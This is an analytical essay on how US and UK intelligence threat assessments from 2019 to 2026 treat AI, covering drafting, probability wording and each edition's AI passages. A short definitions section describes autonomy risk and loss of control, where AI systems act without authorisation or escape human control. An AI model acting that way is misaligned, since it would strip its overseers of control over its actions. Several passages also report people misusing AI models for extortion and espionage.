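# How Intelligence Agencies' Public Threat Assessments Treat Advanced AI

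## What a public threat assessment is and how to read one

A public threat assessment is an unclassified document in which a government's intelligence services describe the dangers they believe their country faces. The services write most of their analysis for presidents, ministers and officials with security clearances. Only a small part reaches legislators and the public, and outsiders have to infer from it how the services rank the dangers. Many of these documents now discuss artificial intelligence, usually in a few sentences or a short chapter. Readers can interpret such a passage better if they know who wrote it, what rules the writers followed, and what probability a word like "likely" represents.

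### Who writes them

The US intelligence community consists of 18 agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's National Intelligence Council (NIC) combines the agencies' views into joint assessments. ODNI publishes the Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) once a year; the 2019 edition was titled Worldwide Threat Assessment. The Director presents it at public hearings in Congress, and in March 2026 the heads of four agencies appeared alongside the Director.

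Congress made this custom a legal duty in December 2020, through Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, now section 3043b of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. By the first Monday in February each year, the Director must send the intelligence and armed services committees an assessment of "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States", after coordinating with the heads of the agencies. The report must be unclassified, though the Director may add a classified annex if needed to protect intelligence sources and methods. If the committees ask, the Director must also testify in an open hearing, and may move anything too sensitive to a closed hearing immediately afterwards. The February deadline is not strict in practice. ODNI released the 2026 edition on 18 March, six weeks late.

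Congress set no time horizon in Section 617, so ODNI chose its own. In the introduction to its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), ODNI says it focuses on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", including those where early attention may prevent something worse. ODNI (2022) used nearly the same wording. But ODNI applies this limit loosely. The 2026 edition also projects that missile threats to the US homeland will grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. The one-year focus alone therefore cannot explain why an assessment omits a slower danger.

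The United Kingdom has no direct equivalent. Its central assessments come from the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where senior officials from across government review and endorse papers for ministers. A supporting staff, the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), usually writes those papers, and its head also chairs the committee. The JIO describes its work as "all-source", meaning that its analysts use secret intelligence, often alongside press and think-tank material, and consult academics, companies and foreign partners. Their subjects include emerging technology. Since the papers go to ministers, the public sees the committee's views mainly when the government releases them or draws on them in a wider publication.

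Domestic security services, which counter spies and terrorists at home, also address the public. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service publishes an annual report, and the heads of Britain's MI5 and the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation give speeches on the threats their officers see. A single service has less need to negotiate wording with other agencies, and it can draw on its own casework. But speeches have no fixed format, so a topic's absence from a speech means even less than its absence from an annual report.

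### From draft to public text

ODNI gives only an outline of how it drafts the ATA. In the 2026 foreword, it says the NIC worked with every part of the intelligence community and with the wider US government. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an older essay in the CIA's archive, describes how analysts drafted a related product, a classified National Intelligence Estimate on the risk of an attack on Yugoslavia. The agencies sent in written contributions, which the Office of National Estimates turned into a draft. About twenty specialists from across the agencies then worked on it before a senior board considered the near-final text. A sentence that gets past so many readers is probably one that none of them strongly opposed, so the process favours cautious wording over sharp claims.

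It is less certain how many contributors shaped the latest edition. In the 2025 foreword, which Small Wars Journal (2025) reproduced, ODNI also credited "foreign and external partners and experts". The 2026 foreword omits that phrase, though this may be only an editorial cut. *‘Little lily pads’*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, gives more reason for doubt. Officials told Reuters that the CIA stopped co-authoring NIC assessments in 2025. The council had relied heavily on CIA analysis and had also lost staff, and two people familiar with the matter said its output slowed. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the process, and an ODNI official said output was close to "historic trendlines". The officials' account concerns NIC assessments in general, so it does not establish that the CIA did not contribute to the 2026 ATA. Still, it is a reason to treat ODNI's claim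 to present the community's "collective insights" with some care.

The last step is to keep classified material out of the public text. On the web page *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, ODNI calls the ATA an "unclassified summary" of the community's evaluation, and in the 2026 foreword it offers policymakers more "in a classified setting". The public text can therefore omit things that officials know. At the Senate hearing that month, a senator asked CIA Director John Ratcliffe whether Russia, China and others were giving Iran the intelligence help it had requested. According to Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026), Ratcliffe said he knew the answer but would give it only in a closed session.

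### What silence does not show

Secrecy is only one possible cause of a gap in the public version. Outsiders can partly check one gap in the 2026 edition, where ODNI left out foreign threats to US elections for the first time in nearly a decade, as Defense One reported. Senator Mark Warner asked Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, whether this meant that no such threat existed for the midterms. She did not claim that it did, and answered that the agencies remained focused on any intelligence that pointed to one. Her office had stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025, The Straits Times reported, and her successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed the briefings, which suggests that the subject was still a concern.

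Climate change is another case. In the migration chapter, ODNI judges that extreme weather will probably continue to drive migration indirectly, by worsening the economies and food supplies of poor countries, although Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, criticised the topic's absence. A topic can lose its own heading and still appear as a cause under another, which is a good reason to search the whole document before calling it missing.

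Gabbard gave one explanation for the choice of topics in her prepared remarks to senators, which form the body of ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). She said the assessment followed "the structure of priorities laid out in the National Security Strategy", the president's statement of policy. ODNI's rules forbid analysts to shape a judgment to suit a policy, but the president's priorities openly influence the order and prominence of topics.

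For AI, one person now holds both roles. On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Clayton in charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force", with the task to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Clayton had already publicly argued against pausing development of the technology. If he is still Director when the next ATA is due, he will send Congress an assessment of AI's dangers while leading a body with a stake in AI's success. Nobody can know yet whether this will affect the text.

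A reader can conclude from an omission only that ODNI left the subject out of its public account that year. The reader can't tell whether analysts have studied the subject, how probable they think it is, or what any classified annex contains. Nor is the omission evidence that a secret paper on the subject exists.

### Two scales for the same words

When analysts do commit to a judgment, they use fixed probability words, known as estimative language. Analysts have long needed such a convention. For the historical survey *Def of Estimative Expressions*, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers explained what various expressions meant to them. They broadly agreed on "likely" and "probable", but not on "possible" or a wide range of verb forms.

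The American convention has seven probability bands, each with two equivalent terms, and appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The current British convention, the "Probability Yardstick", also has seven bands. It appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post within the JIO whose holder leads the analysis profession across government.

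| US terms (ICD 203) | US range | UK term (PHIA) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
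| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its bands, whereas the American bands touch. The two scales agree well at the top and bottom but differ in the middle.

Suppose American and British analysts both conclude from the same evidence that there is a 42 per cent chance that a criminal group will use an AI model to shut down a hospital network within a year. ICD 203 requires the American analysts to call the attack "unlikely", its term for probabilities between 20 and 45 per cent. The British analysts call it a "realistic possibility". A minister who read both papers could easily think that the allies disagreed, and would probably worry more after reading the British one.

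Words that appear on both scales can also mislead. "Unlikely" covers probabilities up to about 35 per cent on the British scale and up to 45 per cent on the American one, so a British reader who applies the British scale to an American document may underrate a danger by ten percentage points. An American analyst can call a 52 per cent probability a "roughly even chance", but the British scale has no term for it.

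The obvious remedy would be to print the number. PHIA argues against this because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 per cent would look more precise than it is. This is a fair objection to single figures, but a weaker one to printing the range beside the word.

Many sentences in public assessments use no term from either scale. The 2026 ATA says armed conflict around the world "may pose a threat to U.S. interests and forces". Gabbard told senators that Pakistan's missile development "potentially could include" intercontinental missiles. "May" and "could" are compatible with almost any probability above zero. British guidance warns against using "might" to hint at a judgment without making it clear. PHIA also tells analysts to define any probability wording that is not on the yardstick.

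Even the official terms may be used less precisely than their definitions suggest. One practitioner, writing in The Cipher Brief, thinks that analysts seldom consult the ICD 203 scale as they write, and calls it "restrictive and cumbersome". This is one person's view, but if it holds widely, "likely" in an American document is closer to everyday usage than to a deliberate choice of the 55 to 80 per cent band.

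### Probability and confidence

Analysts may also attach a confidence level that rates the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. It is separate from the probability of the event. You can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst with a single untested source might put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent but have low confidence in that estimate.

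ODNI's ICD 203 says analysts may base their confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their understanding of the topic, but it does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

British analysts rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low after examining it under three headings, which PHIA calls "Information Base", "Analytical Rigour" and "Complexity & Volatility". The last covers how fast the situation is changing. A forecast about AI models may follow soundly from everything known in March and still merit only moderate or low confidence, because a new model in June could overturn it. Low confidence in a forecast does not mean that the forecast is improbable.

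### The AI terms and four questions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term covers different models from year to year. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for hostile or criminal ends. In her remarks, Gabbard gave the example of cyber actors who used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, healthcare bodies and religious institutions with the victims' own data.

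Autonomy risk is harm from an AI system that takes actions its operators did not instruct or authorise. Its severe form is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very hard or impossible. A drone that selects its own target is "autonomous" in the military sense, but the harm it does is not autonomy risk so long as it does what its commanders sent it to do. Counting every appearance of the word would therefore overstate how much attention the services give to autonomy risk.

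With these terms fixed, a reader can compare documents from different services and years by putting the same four questions to each.

1. Do the authors address capability growth? A statement that AI is important, or that countries are racing to lead in it, is not enough. They have to discuss what frontier AI may be able to do later that it cannot do now.

2. Do they address misuse? A useful answer names who might use the technology and for what.

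3. Do they address autonomy, meaning harm that no human being ordered? A low probability would not by itself justify leaving this out. Under ICD 203, weighing alternatives matters especially where unlikely events could have a high impact.

4. Do they attach a probability or a date? The probability has to be a number or a term from one of the scales, and the date has to belong to the analysts' own forecast. When ODNI writes that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, the year is Beijing's target, and ODNI gives no odds that Beijing will meet it.

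## AI in the US Annual Threat Assessment, 2019 to 2023

US intelligence chiefs wrote publicly about AI for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but only briefly. The 2021 Annual Threat Assessment, which is 27 pages long, mentions AI by name in three sentences. The longer 2023 edition mentions it in two places, the China chapter and a section on technology. Most of this coverage is about what rival states, above all China, want from AI.

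### 2019: a race for specialised systems

Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2019 edition to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 29 January. NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* quotes his judgment that a "global race" in AI was likely to speed up development of "highly capable, application-specific AI systems with national security implications". He defined AI as systems that imitate aspects of human cognition.

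This is a forecast that capabilities will grow, and "likely" is a term from the official scale. But Coats gave no date in that sentence and did not say how fast development was already moving, so it would be hard to show that he was wrong. He was right about the direction, but he described "application-specific" systems, which are built for one kind of job, such as sorting satellite images. The leading systems of the following years were general-purpose models that one user can use for many jobs.

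The senators were more concrete about hostile uses, almost four years before ChatGPT's release. In the transcript of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2019), the chairman, Richard Burr, listed deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio made with AI) and AI itself among tomorrow's threats, and asked how well prepared the agencies were. The vice chairman, Mark Warner, expected deepfakes to make foreign disinformation harder to counter. He also named AI and machine learning among the fields in which China was trying "by hook or by crook" to overtake the United States.

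### No public edition in 2020

No public assessment appeared in 2020. This broke with long practice, since Burr had told the 2019 hearing that his committee had discussed threats in open session since 1995. The practice did not become a legal requirement until Congress passed Section 617 in December 2020.

That explains how the gap could happen but not why it did. The COVID-19 pandemic alone is a weak explanation, because Coats had reported in January and the pandemic did not close offices in Washington until March. The timing of Section 617 suggests that Congress may have acted because no report had arrived, but it does not prove this.

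More than two years passed between the 2019 and 2021 editions, so the public has no annual assessment from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

### 2021: a technology to watch

ODNI returned in 2021 with a different layout. The 2019 edition had covered global threats first and regions second, with about two-thirds of a page on China and Russia together, according to Overt Defense's *US Intelligence Community Releases Annual Threat Assessment* (2021). The 2021 edition opened with three pages on China and three on Russia. In the foreword, ODNI (2021) said it covered functional concerns such as technology "primarily in the sections on threat actors". This layout makes it harder to place a danger that doesn't come from a foreign government.

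The 2021 assessment mentions AI by name three times, all in a half-page section on page 20 called "Emerging Technology". The China chapter does not name AI and refers only to "key technology sectors". ODNI cautioned that the order of topics did not necessarily indicate their importance.

The section's main judgment was that other countries, primarily China, were increasingly challenging US leadership in emerging technologies. ODNI expected new developments to come from more countries "and with less warning". It listed AI, computing, biotechnology and manufacturing as fields that "warrant extra attention", so that analysts could anticipate where they were heading.

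In its 2021 assessment, ODNI treated the path of AI as important but did not describe it, or name anything AI might do in future that it could not already do. ODNI warned that new technologies strengthen states and also put "increasingly sophisticated capabilities in the hands of small groups and individuals". This argument about who gains from cheap technology applies equally to every field ODNI listed, and ODNI gave no example involving AI. It did not discuss harm from an AI system acting without instructions, or give odds or a date for any AI development. The only year in ODNI's section, 2030, is China's own target for leadership in various emerging technologies.

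### 2022: a report older than its release date

ODNI kept a technology heading in the 2022 edition, again among the transnational issues. That edition also shows how out of date these texts can be when the public first sees them. It is dated 7 February, but ODNI released it on 8 March, after Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February. Anyone who took it as a description of the world in March was misled about the largest security event of the year. The 2023 edition was also out of date on AI when ODNI released it.

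### 2023: faster than the rules

The 2023 edition has a longer technology section, "Developments in Technology", which runs over two pages and opens with AI. ODNI wrote that new technologies, "particularly in the fields of AI and biotechnology", were spreading "faster than companies and governments can shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes".

ODNI names no adversary in this sentence, unlike in most of what it had written about AI in 2021. It describes a technology moving faster than the institutions that might restrain it, including companies. The phrase "dangerous outcome" could cover autonomy risk or an accident at an American laboratory as well as a Chinese weapon. But ODNI did not specify which outcomes it had in mind, and the bullet points that follow return to the battlefield, disinformation and foreign intelligence services.

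ODNI came closest to a forecast of capability growth in the next sentence. It judged that the convergence of emerging technologies was "likely to create potentially breakthrough technologies" which nobody could foresee by studying one narrow field at a time, and that these "could" lead to the rapid development of asymmetric threats. "Likely" is again a term from the scale, meaning a 55 to 80 per cent chance, but "potentially" and "could" make the judgement much less informative, because almost any outcome would be consistent with it. ODNI was similarly open-ended about the combination of high-performance computing, big data and machine learning (the technique behind most modern AI), which it said could have "broad yet unidentified consequences".

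This vagueness has some merit. In January 2023 few people could have listed the consequences correctly, and admitting that is better than inventing a list. But a policymaker could do little with such a vague statement.

ODNI was much more exact about hardware. It counted 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers in China as of June 2022, compared with 128 in the United States. It thought China might already have two exascale systems, the fastest class of supercomputer, and said Beijing planned more by 2025. The China chapter said the country had 11 per cent of world chip-making capacity in 2019 and cited a forecast of 18 per cent for 2025, mostly in older kinds of chip, because export controls had made advanced ones harder to produce. Developers need large amounts of computing power to train frontier AI, so these figures bear on who could build it, but ODNI did not draw that connection.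 It treated chips and supercomputers as a general source of "technology surprise".

### Which ideas came before ChatGPT

These editions already contained several themes that now dominate official writing about AI, although ODNI had developed some much further than others.

China's ambitions are the most consistent theme in the assessments. In 2021 ODNI described a "well-resourced and comprehensive strategy" to acquire technology. It said it did not treat Chinese companies as separate from the Chinese state because a policy called Military-Civil Fusion moves technology between civilian and military users, and the National Intelligence Law requires all Chinese entities to share technology and information with the military, intelligence and security services. On this reading, any advance by a Chinese AI company is also available to the military. Warner had made a similar point in 2019 about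 big Chinese technology companies "beholden" to the Communist Party.

ODNI said little about military uses of AI. In 2021 it said that limited resources had forced Russia to concentrate its own research on a few key technologies, such as military applications of AI. This is the only place in that edition where it tied AI to a particular kind of use. In 2023 it said that large-scale simulation and the analysis of massive amounts of data could influence "the future battlefield", but it did not name any weapon or country's programme.

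ODNI was most specific about surveillance and repression. In 2021 it judged that China led the world in using surveillance and censorship against its own population, particularly minorities such as the Uyghurs, and that Beijing was using its help with the pandemic to export surveillance tools. It did not mention AI there. By 2023 it had connected AI to surveillance, writing in the China chapter that the country was rapidly improving its AI and big data analytics, "which could expand beyond domestic use". In a separate section on digital authoritarianism, it judged that over the next several years governments were "likely" to become more sophisticated in their use of existing technologies and to learn quickly how to exploit more intrusive ones, "particularly automated surveillance and identity resolution techniques". Although that judgment does not use the word AI, it is the most complete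 answer in either the 2021 or the 2023 edition to the questions about misuse and dates, because it identifies the users and the purpose and includes a probability term and a rough period.

AI-aided hacking is much harder to find in the assessments. ODNI did not mention AI in the 2021 cyber section or in the 2023 cyber passages on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It came closest in the 2023 technology section, where it said adversaries were collecting and analysing data to make their "espionage, influence, kinetic and cyber attack operations more effective". Machine learning is one obvious way to analyse large amounts of data, but ODNI left readers to infer its use.

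In 2023, ODNI observed that foreign intelligence services could buy much of their advanced equipment commercially, which gave "previously unsophisticated services" a shortcut to becoming serious threats. The same reasoning underlies much of the later concern about AI, including the worry that a model could give an unskilled attacker the abilities of a skilled one. ODNI also warned that advances in fields such as synthetic biology and genomic editing could enable new biological weapons, but it did not list AI among those fields.

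The 2023 sentence about norms restated an established view that technology outruns regulation. Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community* summarises an assessment from Coats's time as Director, which began in 2017. That assessment already listed AI among the technologies of concern and judged that regulation would probably lag behind technical progress.

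### Was the 2026 technology section the first?

The assessment's table of contents lists "Emerging Technology" at page 20 in 2021 and "Developments in Technology" at page 26 in 2023. These entries contradict Kozlowskyj (2026), who wrote in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* that the 2026 edition included a dedicated section on technological challenges "for the first time", covering AI, quantum technologies and semiconductors.

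The claim is wrong as written, but a narrower version might hold. She may have meant the first full chapter on technology, since in 2021 and 2023 the technology section was part of a larger chapter on transnational issues. Or she may have meant the first section to cover AI, semiconductors and quantum technology together, since the 2023 section covers only the first two.

Kozlowskyj also argued that in 2026 ODNI moved beyond listing what individual adversaries can do with particular capabilities and began to treat AI as a force that reshapes competition among all actors at once. The change is smaller than that, because in 2021 ODNI was already describing technologies that empowered states, small groups and individuals alike, and in 2023 it opened its technology section with a problem that affected every government and company. But by then ODNI had not given AI its own passage, separate from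 biotechnology and computing.

### ChatGPT and the 2023 edition

The 2023 Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI, 2023) covers information available as of 18 January, seven weeks after ChatGPT's public release. ODNI published it on 8 March, and Avril Haines, then the Director, testified to senators the same day. Her office's introduction to *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment* (Haines, 2023) lists emerging technologies, climate change and terrorism among the transnational issues she emphasised. OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, six days after the assessment was published.

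The technology section and the chapters on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea do not mention generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request), ChatGPT, language models or deepfakes. ODNI wrote that Russia spreads disinformation through proxy websites, state media and people who pass as independent news sources. It explained how Russian operatives hide where a false story comes from, but did not mention software that could write the story.

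The Annual Threat Assessment did contain one forecast that fits what generative AI can do. It said that over "the next few years" foreign states' malicious use of digital technology would become "more pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex", would further threaten to distort public information, and would probably outpace efforts to protect digital freedoms. The words "automated" and "targeted" fit because an operative with a language model can automate the writing of propaganda and adjust each message to its reader. But spyware and automated accounts would also satisfy the forecast, and nothing in the text suggests that it was made with machine-written content in mind. It deserves much more credit as a description of a trend than as a prediction about generative AI.

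ChatGPT was only weeks old at the cut-off date, and agencies cannot quickly add a new product to a text that many of them have to clear. That excuses some of the omissions, but not the absence of deepfakes, which Burr and Warner had both raised at the open hearing in January 2019.

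## AI in the US Annual Threat Assessment, 2024 to 2026

Analysts finished gathering information for the 2024 edition almost fourteen months after ChatGPT's public release, and ODNI now wrote about generative AI by name. The 2026 edition has a chapter devoted to AI and quantum computing, but the 2024 edition was more specific about who might misuse AI and how.

### 2024: AI in its "industrial age"

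ODNI released the 2024 assessment on 11 March, seven weeks after its information cut-off of 22 January (ODNI, 2024). The technology section, now called "Disruptive Technology", comes first among the transnational issues, but it starts on page 30, after 23 pages on individual states and regional conflicts.

ODNI wrote that advances in machine learning were "moving AI into its industrial age", with potentially huge economic effects "for both winners and followers". It also listed unintended consequences, from deepfakes and misinformation to AI-generated computer viruses "or new chemical weapons". CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quoted almost the whole sentence the day the assessment was released.

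The last item was new, because ODNI's 2023 list of technologies that could enable biological weapons did not include AI. ODNI now linked AI to a weapon of mass destruction, but it gave no probability and did not explain how AI would help.

A bullet point further down the page, on China's progress in drug discovery, partly explains this. Developing a drug takes more than ten years on average and costs billions of dollars. Machine-learning models can shorten the work by predicting how a candidate compound will behave in the body, so that chemists spend less laboratory time on compounds that fail. Chinese researchers had called the use of generative AI for this purpose "revolutionary". But chemists can also use predictions of toxicity to search for poisons. ODNI did not make this connection, and presented drug discovery only as a field in which China was advancing.

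ODNI also did not repeat the warning in the sections where a reader would expect it. The chemical weapons section judged that the use of such weapons "could increase in the near future", especially against dissidents, protesters and refugees, but did not mention AI. The biological weapons section covered synthetic biology and genomic editing, but it did not mention AI either. In the section on cyber crime, ODNI explained that cheap, anonymous online infrastructure was "lowering the technical bar" for new attackers. Many people fear that AI models will have a similar effect. One possible reason for the omission is that technology specialists wrote the warning and the weapons and cyber specialists did not think it urgent enough to repeat.

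In 2024, ODNI also revised its 2023 sentence about technologies that spread faster than anyone can govern them. The 2023 version ended with the difficulty of preventing "dangerous outcomes", and the 2024 version with the narrower difficulty of shaping norms on "civil liberties, privacy, and ethics". ODNI made the next sentence firmer by dropping the word "potentially" and calling converging technologies "likely to create breakthroughs". It gave advanced drones as an example of a threat.

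ODNI's most complete judgment about AI in 2024 was that "during the next several years" governments were "likely" to exploit intrusive new technologies, including generative AI, for transnational repression (pursuing critics and emigrants who live abroad). It is as complete as the 2023 judgment on automated surveillance, but it also covers repression across borders and names the technology.

The supporting evidence is indirect. ODNI reported that at least 74 countries had contracted with private companies for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. This is good reason to expect governments to buy new intrusive tools too, but it is not evidence that any of them had used generative AI against an exile.

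ODNI covered the rest of the subject country by country. It said China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance, healthcare and "intelligent weapons platforms", and that Chinese companies already led the world in voice and image recognition. The Chinese military was researching AI to guide missiles and to detect and identify targets. One state-owned enterprise had signalled plans to invest at least $13.7 billion in AI, chips and other emerging industries. ODNI said Russia was making deepfakes and developing the ability "to fool experts", and thought people in war zones might be among the most valuable targets for deepfakes.

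ODNI said China was making advanced chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining with existing equipment. It also said China would struggle to produce the most advanced chips in quantity and at high quality without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints their smallest features.

### 2025: China's 2030 goal and Russia's battlefield

ODNI reorganised the assessment again in 2025. It put criminal and terrorist groups first and hostile states second, and it dropped the separate technology section. AI now appeared mainly in the sections on China and Russia.

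ODNI's central judgment was that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" is the strongest term on the American probability scale, but here it describes only whether the strategy existed. That was never much in doubt, since Beijing had published a national AI plan in 2017 with 2030 as the date for world leadership. ODNI did not estimate how likely China was to succeed, which was the more uncertain question.

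In the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment, ODNI judged that China would probably reach the top rank in nearly every field of space technology by 2030. ODNI has made no equivalent forecast about AI that includes both a probability and a date.

ODNI repeats the goal in 2026 in slightly different words. It calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says the country "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". ODNI now states the strategy as a fact, having earlier called it "almost certain". Neither edition defines leadership, so ODNI will find it hard to say in 2031 whether China reached the goal. China could have more factories that use AI, or more researchers, while American companies still had the best models. ODNI lists China's talent pool, data, government funding and foreign partnerships as means to drive "AI adoption at scale", which is different from building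 the most capable system.

The 2025 edition was more specific about how AI could be used. ODNI judged that the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to create fake news and imitate online personas. It also reported that Russia was already using AI on the battlefield in Ukraine, including in counter-drone equipment. In 2021, ODNI had mentioned Russian military AI only as a research priority.

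### 2026: a chapter on technology

The 2026 edition has a two-page chapter called "Technological Challenges". AI takes up fewer than 400 words of it, and most of the rest is about quantum computing. The chapter comes directly after the one on threats to the homeland and before the sections on military, space and cyber threats and on weapons of mass destruction.

AI's place near the front of the 2026 assessment means more than it would have in 2024, when ODNI still cautioned, as it had in 2021, that the order of topics did not necessarily show their importance. The 2026 introduction omits that caution, and the order now follows the National Security Strategy. AI's position is therefore good evidence of the administration's priorities, but weaker evidence that analysts now think AI is more dangerous than a cyber attack.

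ODNI opens the passage by calling AI "a defining technology for the 21st century". It then says that continued leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", an economics term for what a company gains by entering a market first, such as loyal customers or influence over technical standards. ODNI does not say what a country would gain. The sentence is also unusual in a threat assessment because it describes an American strength. ODNI describes the threat in the next sentence, saying that other powers' "robust progress" challenges American competitiveness and security advantages.

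In 2023, ODNI counted supercomputers and chip factories without relating them to AI. In its paragraph on chips, it now explains that advanced chips allow "the largest and most expensive models" to train on massive datasets. Only a few regions can design and make such chips, so the United States and China both want to produce them at home.

But ODNI gives no figures, and it does not connect this paragraph to its warning nine pages later, in the section on Taiwan, that a conflict with China may disrupt American access to semiconductor technology "critical to the global economy". Such a conflict could also slow the training of new AI models in the United States, but ODNI does not mention AI there.

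ODNI is most definite about AI in war. It writes that AI "has already been employed in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking" and calls this a significant shift in modern warfare. It does not name the conflicts or the armies, so a reader can't tell whether it means Russia, an ally such as Israel, or the United States itself, and therefore whether it is describing a threat or an American capability. ODNI adds that AI could help to design weapons, influence cyber operations on both sides and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. It also calls for humans to keep control of AI.

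### Where AI appears in the rest of the 2026 edition

ODNI names AI in only three places outside the chapter:

- In the foreword, it expects AI and quantum computing to have "a significant impact on national security".
- In the military section, it says drones will bring real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many armed forces, particularly when combined with commercial satellite imagery and AI.
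- In the overview of China, it lists AI among the areas in which Beijing wants to depend less on the United States.

In 2024 ODNI mentioned AI in at least seven places outside the technology section, including the passages on Chinese intelligence operations and foreign propaganda. AI later became easier to find in the assessment but, by this measure, less connected to the other threats.

In 2026 ODNI does not discuss AI in its coverage of several threats to which AI could plausibly contribute. It describes North Korean IT workers who use false credentials to get jobs with foreign companies, and terrorist propaganda that reaches younger audiences through technology. It also warns that bioinformatics, synthetic biology and genomic editing could lead to new biological threats. ODNI no longer mentions the new chemical weapons it included in 2024, and does not say whether analysts changed their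 minds.

Press coverage focused more on AI's new prominence than on the lost detail. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that ODNI treated AI "far more prominently than in 2024 and 2025" and increasingly in strategic terms. Kozlowskyj welcomed the chapter as a sign that ODNI had begun to treat AI as a force in global competition. Defense One is right about AI's prominence in the report's order and headings. But ODNI made its treatment more strategic partly by leaving out cases, and a policymaker deciding what to defend against would probably find the scattered remarks of 2024 more useful.

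The criticism in Defense One that the assessment "skips disinformation" is fair as a comment on AI. ODNI defines generative AI in the chapter as models that can create realistic video and audio, but never mentions that someone might use them to deceive. Taken literally, the criticism is slightly too strong, because ODNI includes disinformation among Russia's tools for pressure short of war.

### What Gabbard added on cyber threats

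The 2026 assessment and the testimony about it differ most on hacking. ODNI's cyber section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups. It reports that ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, are moving to "faster, high-volume attacks", but it does not mention AI. The assessment links AI to hacking only in its technology chapter, where ODNI says AI "has the potential" to influence offensive and defensive cyber operations.

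Gabbard gave a much stronger judgment at the hearing than the assessment did. In her written statement, published by ODNI (2026), she said that AI innovation "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain" and that both attackers and defenders would increasingly use AI tools to work faster and more effectively. "Likely" is a term from the official scale, unlike the assessment's phrase "has the potential".

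Gabbard kept the judgment in her remarks to both committees. In the Senate, she introduced the part about attackers and defenders with "The IC assesses", which credits it to the whole intelligence community (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard, 2026). She also told senators that her briefing conveyed the community's views and not her own. If so, the agencies had agreed on a judgment about AI and hacking that ODNI left out of the cyber section of their joint assessment.

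An editor may have decided that the technology chapter was enough, or the drafters may have finished the cyber section before the agencies agreed on the stronger wording. Gabbard's statement also differs from the assessment on other points, which is consistent with the second explanation. For example, ODNI says in the assessment that North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year, while Gabbard said the thefts alone probably brought in $2 billion in 2025. The figures are compatible, but hers is more specific and more alarming, as is her judgment on AI.

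Gabbard's example was the August 2025 extortion of governments, healthcare bodies and religious institutions. She attributed it to "cyber actors" in the written text and at both hearings, without naming a country, a group or the tool.

At least one press report says China ran the operation, but nothing in her three statements supports this. The reporter may have merged two cases. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, described an extortion campaign carried out with Claude against a very similar list of victims and attributed it to a cybercriminal. That November it attributed a separate espionage campaign, also carried out with Claude, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The distinction matters because extortion by a criminal shows what people can do with AI without a government's backing.

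The example shows that such attacks happen, but it is weak evidence for the forecast. To show that AI accelerates the threat, Gabbard would need to compare the number or speed of attacks with and without AI, and account for defenders, who she says are using the same tools. The forecast may well be right, but she gave the public little information to check it with.

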